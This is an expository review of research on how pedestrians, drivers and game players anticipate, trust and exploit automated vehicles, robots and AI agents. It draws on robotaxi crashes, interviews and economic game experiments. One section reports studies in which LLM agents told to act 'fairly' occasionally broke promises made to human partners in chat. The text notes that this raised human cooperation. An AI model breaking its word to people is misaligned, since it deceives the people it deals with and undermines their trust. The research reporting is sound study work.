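# How People Change Their Behaviour Around Automated Vehicles, Robots and Software Agents

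## How people anticipate one another, and what changes with a machine

Robotaxis, delivery robots, warehouse machines and trading programs work among people who did not buy them, do not supervise them and cannot give them instructions. Such a person is a *co-actor*, someone who shares a space or a task with an automated agent and has to take its behaviour into account without controlling it. Psychologists, engineers and economists study how co-actors learn what these agents do and change their own behaviour in response. Much of the evidence comes from roads, where ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians mix with automated vehicles (AVs), cars whose software does all the driving on at least some roads. An AV that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi.

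A minor crash in Denver is an example of the trouble that can follow. At about 2:30 p.m. on 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi, on trial before the service opened to the public, stopped on West 8th Avenue at Delaware Street, an intersection with no stop sign or painted crosswalk. A car stopped behind it, and a third car hit the second and pushed it into the Waymo. Both drivers said that the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one had seen nobody crossing. A Waymo spokesperson said that the car had yielded to a pedestrian waiting at the curb cut, who then crossed safely. Metzger (2026) notes in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, published by the local outlet Westword, that state law requires vehicles to yield to pedestrians at every intersection, with or without a painted crosswalk.

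The risk of being hit from behind after stopping for a pedestrian the following driver can't see is older than driverless taxis. Waymo (2016) described a street where pedestrians start to cross while traffic keeps going, and where drivers have to brake because the car ahead has stopped for someone they may not be able to see. In one case there, the software in a Lexus test car began braking for a pedestrian, the test driver took over and finished the stop, and the vehicle behind ran into the Lexus. Any driver who stops for a hidden pedestrian can cause the same surprise. An automated vehicle probably does so more often, because the driver behind has a view partly blocked by the car ahead, while most robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) that cover the full circle around the car, out to more than three football fields according to the trade site The Robot Report.

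### Movement, custom and belief

Psychologists call it *joint action* when two or more people coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in the world. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, use the example of two people moving a sofa. Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), in *Prediction in Joint Action*, include driving in heavy traffic, because people could never do it smoothly or fast enough by only reacting to one another. Each person has to predict what the others will do, when, and where. People base these predictions on the movement they can see, shared rules and customs, and beliefs about what kind of agent they are dealing with.

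People can always use movement to anticipate one another. Sebanz and Knoblich argue that people predict the outcome of an action they are watching by simulating it in their own motor system. In one experiment they describe, people watched only the beginning of a dart throw and had to say where the dart would land. They did better with videos of their own earlier throws than with videos of somebody else's, which suggests that prediction improves the more closely the watcher's body matches the thrower's. *Empirical Research for Mixed Traffic Research*, by He, Zhou and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Kalantari and colleagues (2023) in which 32 pairs, each a driver and a pedestrian, met at an unmarked intersection in linked simulators. Who went first depended more on how the two moved than on traits such as sensation-seeking.

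A robot arm has no counterpart in the watcher's body, but a driver watching another car knows from experience how a person brakes for a light or edges into a gap. That knowledge carries over to an AV only as far as the software drives like a person. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 52 residents of American robotaxi cities, of whom 23 described the cars' driving as human-like and 11 described it as unnatural. One cyclist remembered an AV stopping about two feet away at a red light, where drivers usually leave closer to five. Cyclists use cues like this to judge whether a driver has noticed them.

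People also take cues from drivers' faces. Of the same 52 people, 31 mentioned making eye contact with human drivers, and nine said they looked for eye contact with an AV too. Twenty were unsure whether an AV had detected them.

When people can't tell from movement alone what someone will do, they rely on custom. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate and to give up some short-term advantage in order to do so. Highway drivers keep such an agreement so that they all get home. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital has good reason to break it, and may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. Coordination breaks down when someone abandons the agreement without signalling.

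A machine can follow every written rule and still depart from the customs of local drivers. Colorado law supported the Waymo's stop in Denver. But if drivers on West 8th Avenue seldom stop for a pedestrian at an unpainted corner, those behind the Waymo had no reason to expect it to, and nothing on the car indicated that it followed a stricter standard. One resident made the same complaint more generally, telling Nordhoff and colleagues that AVs "will stop in places that human drivers wouldn't stop".

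That leaves beliefs about the agent. Sebanz and Knoblich report a series of experiments in which people pressed a left key for a red ring and a right key for a green one. The ring was pictured on a pointing finger, and people slowed down when the finger pointed towards the wrong key, even though its direction was irrelevant. When two people split the task, one colour each, they still slowed down, although each had only one key to press. This happened even when they could not see each other. People who did half the task alone did not slow down in this way. Each player had evidently kept the partner's half in mind without needing to. Sebanz and Knoblich also cite unpublished data in which people did not keep a partner's task in mind when a machine controlled the partner's actions.

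An unpublished result from a laboratory task is weak evidence for claims about traffic, and a driver in a city full of robotaxis has far more practice with machines than the participants had. But the result fits a point that Klein, Woods and colleagues make on other grounds. People often predict a teammate by asking what they themselves would be thinking in the teammate's place, and this shortcut usually fails with machines. Without it, people rely on their general beliefs about robot cars, which vary a great deal. Two residents whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed live among much the same vehicles, but one merges in front of AVs because they will stop, while the other waits for an AV to go before crossing.

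### Three senses of "unpredictable"

Klein, Woods and colleagues hold that partners in any joint activity must be mutually predictable, since people can plan their own actions only if they can foresee what the others will do. They ask that an automated agent act "neither capriciously nor unobservably", and note that, ironically, making an agent more adaptable may also make it less predictable. If a system keeps adjusting to the people around it, they may stop trying to adjust to it because its behaviour keeps changing. The argument is conceptual and concerns operators and teammates more than strangers at an intersection.

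However, people can manage well beside things they cannot predict in detail. Sebanz and Knoblich give the example of a windsurfer, who keeps correcting the board without a separate model of each gust and wave. A driver can treat an AV the same way, by hanging back and reacting to whatever it does, and 15 of the residents in the interviews reported slowing down to leave an AV more room. This works best with good feedback. In an experiment by Knoblich and Jordan (2003), people had to keep a circle on a moving target, using one key to speed the circle up and another to slow it down. Pairs with one key each eventually did as well as individuals with both, but only if each partner heard a tone when the other pressed a key. Brake lights give a following driver similar information, but they give it late and don't show why the car is braking.

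An agent can be hard to anticipate for three reasons, and how far people can adapt depends on which one applies. The agent may vary at random, acting differently in the same situation. Watching it for longer teaches people how much its actions vary but not which comes next, so they can only protect themselves by leaving a bigger margin. It may instead follow rules, or respond to facts, that people cannot see. Such an agent can baffle newcomers even if it is perfectly consistent, but people who have met it many times can predict it. Or somebody may have changed the agent recently. A company can update the software of a whole fleet at once, and the people who knew the old behaviour best will then be the most confident in their wrong expectations.

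The Denver stop looks like a case of hidden rules and hidden facts, as do many of the complaints in the interviews. Eighteen people spoke of uncertainty about an AV's next move, ten called AVs predictable, and 20 said that the cars behave consistently in similar conditions. These are counts of who raised each theme and shouldn't be read as poll results, but they suggest that an agent can be reliable and still hard to anticipate. One resident had worked out a hidden rule. He was sure that an approaching AV would slow for him because "it always slows down the same way".

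### Behavioural adaptation

Road-safety researchers had a name for this sort of learning long before robotaxis. In 1987 the OECD set up an expert group to ask why safety improvements sometimes deliver less than engineers expect. The group's report, *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), gave the field its definition of *behavioural adaptation*, which is behaviour that may follow a change to the system of roads, vehicles and users and that the people who made the change did not intend. Anti-lock brakes are the classic case. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which drivers with the new brakes followed the car ahead more closely, which offset some of the added safety.

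The effect does not always appear. The same review lists two studies in which drivers with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead, watched the road less and reacted more slowly. In another, such drivers changed neither their speed nor their following distance. Rämä and Kulmala, in *Definition of Behavioural Adaptation*, argue that two decades of experience with electronic driving aids call for changes to parts of the OECD's wording. The phrase "not intended" certainly needs care with AVs. A company that programs its cars to stop for anyone who steps off the kerb can foresee that some people will do so more often, but this still counts as behavioural adaptation because the company did not intend it.

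Older theories held that drivers aim for an acceptable level of risk, so they respond to added safety by taking more risk. Rudin-Brown and Noy instead emphasise the driver's mental model, meaning what the driver thinks a system does, which depends on the system's feedback, the driver's trust in it and personality. In *Investigation of Behavioral Adaptation to Lane Departure Warnings* (2002), they tested this by having people type in numbers while driving in a simulator and on a test track, with a device that warned them when they drifted out of lane. Reliable warnings improved lane-keeping, but drivers tended to trust the device highly even when the experimenters had deliberately made it inaccurate. People who believe that outside forces govern events, and people with little taste for thrills, were more likely to report growing trust in either version. If people who use a device can trust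 it highly when it is inaccurate, there is little reason to expect better judgement from people who only pass one in the street.

Nordhoff and colleagues extend the concept from users to everyone else on the road. How these co-actors change their behaviour depends on what they predict the machine will do, and this can lead to three problems. Someone who correctly expects a machine to give way can *take advantage* of it by cutting in or stepping out. (In laboratory games, people exploit a cooperative machine more readily than an equally cooperative person, a pattern known as algorithm exploitation.) Someone who expects the wrong thing *misreads* the machine. Someone who has no expectation when it acts is *surprised*, as the Denver drivers apparently were. Designers cannot solve all three problems in the same way, because making a machine easier to predict should reduce misreading and surprise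 but also lets people know how far they can take advantage of it.

Of the 52 residents interviewed, 19 said they were more cautious around AVs and 17 said they let the AV go first, while only 10 described taking advantage of AVs.

### What each kind of study can show

In interviews, people can explain their reasons, but only those they remember and are willing to admit. Surveys that ask people to imagine meeting an AV are even weaker evidence, because respondents may be wrong about what they would do. The rest of the evidence comes from four kinds of study, and He and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of each.

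In a driving or pedestrian simulator, researchers can show every participant the same AV at the same moment, change one thing at a time and stage encounters too dangerous for a real street. But nobody in a simulator can get hurt, so a participant who steps in front of a virtual car might not do the same with a real one. Simulators are therefore better for comparing two conditions than for estimating how many seconds of gap pedestrians want on a real street.

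Short sessions are a further problem, because an hour-long experiment mostly records first impressions, before people have adapted. Mbelekani and Yang (2023), in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, cite a month-long study in which most drivers became comfortable with adaptive cruise control after about two weeks, or 2,800 kilometres, and another in which drivers' understanding and trust settled by the fifth use. Pedestrians may learn at a different pace.

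In a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, a hidden human drives a real vehicle that participants are meant to believe is automated. The deception does not always work. In a 2020 study by Detjen and colleagues, four of the 12 participants thought that a person was in control, and the participants trusted the human driver more. Even when everyone is fooled, the hidden driver still brakes and steers like a person, so researchers learn what people do because they *believe* a car is automated, but little about how they cope with the way software actually moves.

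Recordings of real traffic have the opposite strengths, since no experimenter is present and the risks are real. AVs log the position and speed of everyone around them, and some companies have released the data. The motion part of Waymo's public dataset holds 103,354 clips totalling 574 hours, from which researchers can compare how drivers behave behind an AV and behind a human driver. However, the companies collected the data to develop driving software, and each clip lasts 20 seconds, too short to show impatience building slowly. The recordings also don't show what anyone was thinking. A driver who follows an AV closely may trust its smooth driving, want it to hurry up, or not have noticed that it is an AV.

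Crash records cover the outcome that matters most, but they are sparse because crashes are rare and minor events often go unreported. The reports also come from fleet operators, drivers and police, who complete them with uneven care. They are more useful for determining fault than for understanding drivers' psychology. Denver's police cited the third driver for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash. The citation doesn't show whether either driver would have been readier for the stop if a person had been driving the car in front.

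## Why people take advantage of agents that always give way

The resident who merges in front of AVs is taking a risk because he or she expects them to stop. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that risk is worth taking.

Take a pedestrian at the kerb with a car approaching. If he steps out and the car yields, he gains G, the value of crossing now instead of later. If he steps out and the car does not yield, he loses L, the cost of a collision. If he waits, he neither gains nor loses. When the car yields with probability p, stepping out is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero only if

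p > L/(G + L).

Suppose a collision is a thousand times as bad as a quick crossing is good, so that G = 1 and L = 1000. The threshold is then 1000/1001, or about 0.999. If drivers yield 98 times in 100, stepping out has an expected value of about −19, and a sensible pedestrian waits. If an automated car yields 9,999 times in 10,000, the expected value is about +0.9, and he goes. A difference of less than two percentage points in how often vehicles yield is therefore enough to change the pedestrian's best choice.

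The threshold depends on how much a person could gain or lose. For someone in such a hurry that G = 10, stepping out is worthwhile once p passes 0.990. A light delivery robot at walking pace can do little harm, and if the harm from bumping into it only equals the benefit of a quick crossing, cutting in front of it is worthwhile as soon as it is more likely than not to stop. People should therefore be much more tempted to push past a slow robot than to walk out in front of a car.

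Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, models encounters between pedestrians and AVs as a game of "chicken", in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At crosswalks, the pedestrian usually loses. His short account of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), notes that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and can't rule out a drunk or inattentive driver. The small chance that a driver won't stop deters them from crossing, even if the driver doesn't intend to threaten them. An AV that reliably stops removes this deterrent, so pedestrians can cross as they please as long as the car can see them in time to brake.

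Millard-Ball expects this to slow AVs down in dense city centres. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures he considers. Pedestrians might take over city centres, governments might hold them back with fences and fines, or people might keep driving themselves because pedestrians still give way to human drivers. In the game, if F is the average fine a pedestrian can expect for stepping out, the threshold rises to (L + F)/(G + L). Once F is as large as G, pedestrians gain nothing on average by stepping out, even in front of a car that always stops.

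The argument also depends on pedestrians knowing which cars drive themselves, a condition from Millard-Ball's paper that The Drive reports in *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. If they can't tell, the relevant probability is an average over all the cars they might be facing. With the numbers above, stepping out would be worth the risk only once AVs made up more than 95% of traffic. This condition matters less for today's robotaxis, whose sensors make them easy to recognise.

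Millard-Ball called the model a thought experiment, and under its logic a pedestrian would treat a perfectly careful human driver the same way as an automated one. But many people pass up an easy gain at a stranger's expense, even when nobody will ever find out. Economists and psychologists have used games played for money to study whether people are as considerate towards machines.

### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

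People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same position. Researchers call this gap the *machine penalty*, and the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. One possible explanation is that people expect the machine to be selfish and act selfishly first to protect themselves. Another is *algorithm exploitation*, in which people expect the machine to cooperate but take advantage of it anyway.

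In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to tell these apart. They recruited 1,975 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market. Each person played one of five games once, for money, with either an anonymous person or an AI, and knew which it was. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. In the four standard games, players also guessed what their partner would do.

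The Trust game is the most revealing of the standard games. The first player can end it at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for the second player with nothing for the first. First players trusted AIs about as often as people (78% against 74%). But 75% of second players chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI had. Yet 83% of those facing an AI had expected it to cooperate, compared with 79% of those facing a person.

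In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Karpus and colleagues later illustrated it with two cars that meet on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. If both slow down, they pass easily. Each driver would rather push on while the other slows, but if both push on, both have to stop. The payoffs in the Chicken game are closer to those in the crossing game above. A player who pushes on gets 100 points if the partner yields and nothing if the partner also pushes on. A player who yields gets 70 points if the partner also yields and 20 if the partner pushes on. A player who cares only about points should therefore push on whenever the partner is more than 40% likely to yield.

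| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, so mistrust can't explain the gaps in behaviour. The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply like to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns 50 points instead of 100 but leaves the partner with nothing. Few people did this, and the difference between the cooperation rates of 86% and 80% was within chance. People took advantage of the AI mostly when they gained by it.

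The first player in the Trust game may be acting selfishly rather than kindly, since trusting can pay off for someone who expects a fair return. So the team invented a game, Reciprocity, in which the second player can do the first a favour at some risk and with no prospect of earning more by it. The first player then either shares the proceeds equally or takes everything. After a favour from a person, 43% of first players shared, compared with 22% after a favour from an AI. The groups were small, at 49 and 51 people, but the difference was in the same direction as in the Trust game.

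The evidence for exploitation is weakest in Chicken, the game of the three most like an encounter in traffic. In four further experiments, the team changed how it described the AI, telling half of the players that the AI's winnings went to the institution it represented. Exploitation persisted in the Trust game but shrank in Chicken, and people cooperated more in general, which the team attributed partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

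### Americans, Japanese and the price of trusting

All of those players came from one American website. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the instructions, kept the stakes comparable and compared the results with those of 604 American players from the earlier study.

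Japanese players reciprocated 56% of the time with an AI and 66% of the time with a person, a gap of ten percentage points, compared with 41 points for American players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players cooperated with AIs and people at almost the same rate (41% and 42%). Japanese and American players barely differed in how they treated other people.

The first player gives up a safe 30 points for a chance at 70, so trusting earns more on average only if more than 3/7 (about 43%) of second players reciprocate.

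| Second players | First player | Share who reciprocated | Average points from trusting (safe option: 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Person | 75% | 52.5 |
| United States | AI | 34% | 23.8 |
| Japan | Person | 66% | 46.2 |
| Japan | AI | 56% | 39.2 |

An AI that trusts Americans loses about six points a game compared with not playing, while one that trusts people in Japan gains about nine. The American figure comes from only 77 people, of whom 26 reciprocated, so the true rate could be slightly above 3/7, the rate at which the AI would break even. But nothing suggests that an AI could earn nearly as much from Americans as a person does. Karpus and colleagues, whose AIs copied human behaviour, pointed out in 2021 that a machine that learned from its own encounters would come to expect less cooperation and might offer less in return.

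After each game the players rated their feelings about the result from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). Among those who had exploited a cooperative partner, the average guilt rating was:

- 0.7 for Americans who had exploited an AI
- 1.5 for Americans who had exploited a person
- 2.5 for Japanese who had exploited an AI

Japanese participants felt about the same whether they had exploited a human or an AI. Americans who exploited an AI were happier about it than Japanese participants who did the same.

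The data in the 2025 paper are too weak to support its abstract's description of algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan. The ten-point gap in the Trust game was not significant, but by the team's estimate the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. It is safer to conclude that the Japanese participants exploited AIs less than the Americans did, a difference that was statistically clear in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

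Nobody has established why the countries differ. Traditions that attribute souls to objects may play a part, and one study found Japanese people more willing than Americans to believe that robots can feel. However, a survey of 50 studies found that Japanese people view robots less favourably than people in several Western countries do. Karpus and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as greater concern for one's reputation or a habit of thinking about who would benefit from the machine. They define culture only by country of residence, so differences in language or economic conditions could also be responsible.

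One suggestion is that driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York if people behave on the streets as they did in the games. That would be a weak test, because many other things affect where companies launch taxis. A better test would compare how often people cut in front of the same cars, running the same software, in both cities.

### Language-model agents that sometimes break a promise

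The AIs in these games could not talk. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play a Prisoner's Dilemma after exchanging messages with their partner, who was either another student or an agent running on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner in each, so nobody could build a reputation. In half of the experiment, players knew from the start whether their partners were people or machines. In the other half, they knew only that a partner might be either.

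The payoffs appear in an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024). If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other got 10.

The agents' instructions differed by a few lines. A *cooperative* agent was told to care about its partner's feelings and points as well as its own. A *selfish* agent was told to maximise its own points and ignore its partner's. A *fair* agent was told to value fairness and both sides' interests but to give its own somewhat more weight. No agent was told to cooperate, defect or keep its word. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, the selfish ones mostly defected, and the fair ones usually cooperated but occasionally broke a promise.

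Students who knew what they were playing with cooperated slightly less often with the fair agents than with other students, a difference well within chance. They cooperated much less with the selfish agents, as one would expect, but also clearly less with the cooperative ones, by about half a standard deviation.

The payoffs can't explain why students took advantage of the cooperative agents. Defecting earns 10 points more than cooperating when the partner is certain to cooperate (80 instead of 70), and 30 points more when the partner defects (40 instead of 10). A student who cared only about the payoff would have defected against every partner, and had the least to gain from defecting against the cooperative agents. Distrust doesn't explain it either, because the students rated those agents as more trustworthy and likeable than other students.

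Wang and colleagues think the fair agents behaved most like people. Many people cooperate with strangers at some cost to themselves but stop when the other side doesn't cooperate, which economists call *strong reciprocity*. An agent that sometimes holds back looks like this kind of partner, while one that always cooperates looks like a service. The questionnaire answers partly fit this explanation. Students who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other participants had cooperated. Those who played with cooperative agents disagreed about whether others repaid the agents' generosity or exploited it. In the earlier version, students also rated the cooperative agents as less intelligent than people.

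Students and fair agents agreed to cooperate in 87.5% of their conversations, a higher rate than in conversations between students. The students then broke their word to fair agents more often than to one another, but the fair agents still matched human partners overall, partly because they secured more promises.

Wang and colleagues found that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, even more than with agents that never did. It would be rash to design an agent around this result, because it pools all three kinds of agent. The most honest agents were mostly cooperative and the least honest mostly selfish, and these differed in much besides honesty. Wang and colleagues describe the links as correlations and note that nearly all their participants were Chinese students.

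Wang's agents may also be out of date. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. Their experiments didn't use Wang's personas, so a newer model with the "fair" instructions might still cooperate. But a company that used a current model in such a game without any instructions about fairness could get something closer to Wang's selfish agent.

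### Guilt, retaliation and norms

Karpus and colleagues ruled out mistrust and the wish to win as reasons why people treat machines in ways they wouldn't treat other people. They also ruled out ordinary prejudice against outsiders, because people cooperate less with outsiders mainly when they expect less cooperation from them, and the players in this study expected as much cooperation from AIs as from people.

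The simplest remaining explanation is that people don't feel bad about exploiting a machine. The guilt ratings and older brain research support this. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which a brain region involved in working out other people's thoughts was active when people played against a person but not when they played against a computer. In another experiment, a region linked to negative emotion responded more strongly to unfair offers from a person than to unfair offers from a machine.

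But the players in the Karpus experiments rated their guilt after learning the result, and people who have just exploited a partner may talk themselves out of feeling bad about it. The ratings also come only from players who exploited their partner, so they presumably leave out the players who would have felt worst and so chose to share. To show that guilt holds people back, an experimenter would have to change how guilty people expect to feel and see whether they cooperate more.

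von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, came close to doing this by changing who got the machine's money. In an online experiment with 1,198 people, players were considerably more generous and more inclined to return a favour when they knew that a human being would receive the machine's winnings than when they knew that nobody would. This suggests that part of the machine penalty is really a penalty for having no victim. In the Japanese experiments nobody received the AI's points. The 2021 experiments in which the winnings went to an institution still produced exploitation in the Trust game, so an anonymous organisation may not be enough. On the street, this would make a robotaxi with a passenger visible in the back seat a different proposition from an empty one. Cutting in front of the first delays somebody, while cutting in front of the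 second mostly costs a company a few seconds.

Fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain the gap in one-shot games directly, since an anonymous human partner can't retaliate any more than an AI can. But it could still have an effect through habit. Karpus and colleagues point out that an angry look from another driver is a mild punishment, which a self-driving car can't give. People who have learned to expect such looks may behave well towards other people even when no look is possible. There is also some direct evidence that sanctions matter. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites experiments by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners people believed were machines.

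In repeated games, a machine can retaliate against people who exploit it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the rest against each other. Each player got 30 points a round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 37. Compared with continued cooperation, exploiting a partner that never forgives gains seven points once, then loses 13 in every later round, or 52 over the average of four more rounds. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move, and it punished defection for longer than people do.

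Without any chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds, and an estimated 40% of them followed a strategy of always defecting. One conversation before each game raised cooperation to 84%. Chatting before every round added almost nothing for those who played against the AI, and in this condition people cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The gap was no longer statistically significant by the last three games, but there was no sign that people cooperated less with the AI. People also tended to reciprocate move by move with a person but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the one-shot games.

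This is the best evidence that the penalty is not a fixed feature of how people deal with machines. However, Anwar and Georgalos ran no games between people without chat, so their data can't show whether the penalty applies to a silent machine even in a long game. The silent condition also resembles traffic more closely, since a pedestrian and a car can't hold a conversation and the car won't have a record of the pedestrian next week.

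The remaining explanation is that people apply the social rules they keep with one another only weakly to machines. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some players could share money with others, and some could punish those who refused. People who helped others or punished the selfish gained more trust than bots that did the same. Trust depended on how far people thought others agreed about the rules.

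Wang's questionnaires also support this. Students' beliefs about how often other participants cooperated were the strongest predictor of whether they cooperated themselves, both with machines and with people. But Wang's team asked for these estimates after the game, and somebody who has just defected ten times may well assume that everyone else did too.

Norms would also explain why the penalty can disappear in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players received only anonymous feedback on the group as a whole. The group's behaviour predicted whether people cooperated, but a partner's label as human or AI did not. When players can't see who gave what, they can't single out a machine to take advantage of, and they seem to go along with the group.

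The three explanations overlap, and the experiments don't settle how much each contributes. Guilt fits the difference between the two countries best, but the evidence for it comes from ratings given afterwards. The threat of retaliation can't explain the gap in one-shot games, but it gives people a strong reason to behave in long ones. The evidence on norms is the broadest, and it also suggests why Wang's obliging agents did worse than the fair ones. People may feel that they owe something to a partner who could have refused. Karpus and colleagues similarly suggested in 2021 that people don't see a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice because they think it only does what it was programmed to do.

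### From two-dollar games to the street

An American second player who exploited an AI in the Trust game earned 100 points instead of 70, a gain of 60 cents at two cents a point. Such small stakes could distort the results in either direction, since people give up little by being decent but may also see a little selfishness as trivial. Saving ten seconds at a crossing is not worth much more, though, so the games are realistic enough in that respect.

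The bigger difference is in what people can lose. The second player in the Trust game already knows that the AI has cooperated, so exploiting it carries no risk. The nearest equivalent on a road is a car that has already stopped, or a delivery robot standing still on the pavement. A pedestrian in front of a moving car has to guess what it will do, as a Chicken player does, but a player who guesses wrong loses 20 points, while the pedestrian might be seriously injured. The drop in cooperation with AI was smaller in Chicken than in the Trust game and less reliable when the team repeated the experiment. This suggests that people will take advantage of machines most readily once the machine has visibly given way, and much less readily while it is still approaching.

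Most of these games are also anonymous and played once. Streets have bystanders, passengers and cameras on the cars, all of which might restrain people. But somebody who lives among robotaxis meets the same software hundreds of times, and can learn from each crossing how reliably it stops, which improves their estimate of p. Unlike GPT-5.2 in the repeated game, a robotaxi gives way just as readily after people have cut it off. Firmer driving would give people less reason to take advantage, but it would pose some risk to pedestrians who misjudge whether a car will stop.

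The games give good reason to expect that some people will exploit a cautious machine, more in some countries than in others, even though they don't expect it to treat them badly. The games don't show how many people will do so on real streets, where pedestrians have been meeting cautious vehicles and robots for several years.

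## Pedestrians and bystanders around cautious vehicles and robots

If pedestrians respond to the incentive in the crossing game, they should step out sooner, and into shorter gaps, in front of robotaxis than in front of ordinary cars. A proper test would follow the same people on the same streets for months while both kinds of car approached at similar speeds. Researchers have so far done only parts of such a test, by sending volunteers to cross among working robotaxis, picking out pedestrians in recordings from sensor-carrying cars, and staging crossings in virtual streets. Where they compared the two kinds of vehicle, people were mostly more careful near the automated one. Some people do take advantage of the machines' caution, and others obstruct or attack the machines without saving any time.

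### Crossing among working robotaxis

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied pedestrians at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, on a two-way road in a Chinese district where robotaxis carry paying passengers. Thirty-three people, nearly all under 35, each spent 20 minutes crossing back and forth as many times as they safely could. Robotaxis passed at random among the cars, buses and trucks, and one from the Chinese company Pony AI drove through repeatedly. The researchers told participants that this car was fully unmanned, although a safety driver sat in the front seat and never intervened.

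Participants rated their trust in AVs on a six-point scale before and after the experiment, and trust rose. In the crossing game, people who trust the car more have more reason to go, so the result suggests bolder crossing, but the paper reports no measure of boldness. A drone at 50 metres filmed every crossing, and the footage would show waiting times and accepted gaps, but the published analysis covers only the questionnaires. The researchers did not ask about trust in human drivers. Volunteers who meet a company's car, wear sensors for 20 minutes and then answer the same questions again may also give higher ratings because they think the researchers want them.

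People who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without watching the traffic, trusted AVs more both before and after the session. Chang and colleagues suggest that they learned this trust because the AVs responded safely to every mistake. That would be worrying, since a human driver might not respond safely to the same mistake. But the team's model doesn't support this explanation, because careless walkers did not gain significantly more trust during the session than careful ones. With 33 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

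The gain in trust varied with how comfortable people felt about crossing in front of an AV. But the researchers asked about comfort only after the crossings, alongside the second trust rating, so people who had enjoyed the session would tend to score high on both. The published table is also inconsistent here, because it lists an estimate as significant even though it is smaller than its standard error.

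### How people move near a car with sensors on its roof

Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, studied pedestrians' movements rather than their opinions. They used nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars carrying AV sensors in Boston and Singapore, and selected 137 adults who crossed the road in front of the recording car. They divided these crossings into 1,875 one-second steps, classified each as slowing down or speeding up, and trained a statistical model to predict the classification. Its inputs included the car's speed relative to the pedestrian, how fast the car was growing in the pedestrian's field of view, and how far the pedestrian still had to walk.

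The direction of the danger mattered most. Al-Haideri and Farooq used one score for danger ahead of the pedestrian and another for danger behind. Each score rises as the car lies more directly in that direction and as the time to a collision gets shorter. People tended to speed up when the danger lay ahead and slow down when it lay behind. Those who had faced danger ahead three seconds earlier tended to slow down, so the burst of speed seems to be brief. People with a long way left to walk also tended to hurry, most clearly when they had about 15 to 20 metres to go.

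Hurrying out of the car's way looks more like wariness than exploitation, since somebody certain that the car will stop has no need to hurry. The evidence is weak, though. The model was right about 58% of the steps held back for testing, while guessing "slow down" every time would have been right about 52%, so the model evidently leaves out most of what makes a person change pace. Al-Haideri and Farooq also had no human-driven cars for comparison, and people may well hurry the same way in front of any car. A person may even have been driving the recording car, in which case "AV" here means a car that looks like one.

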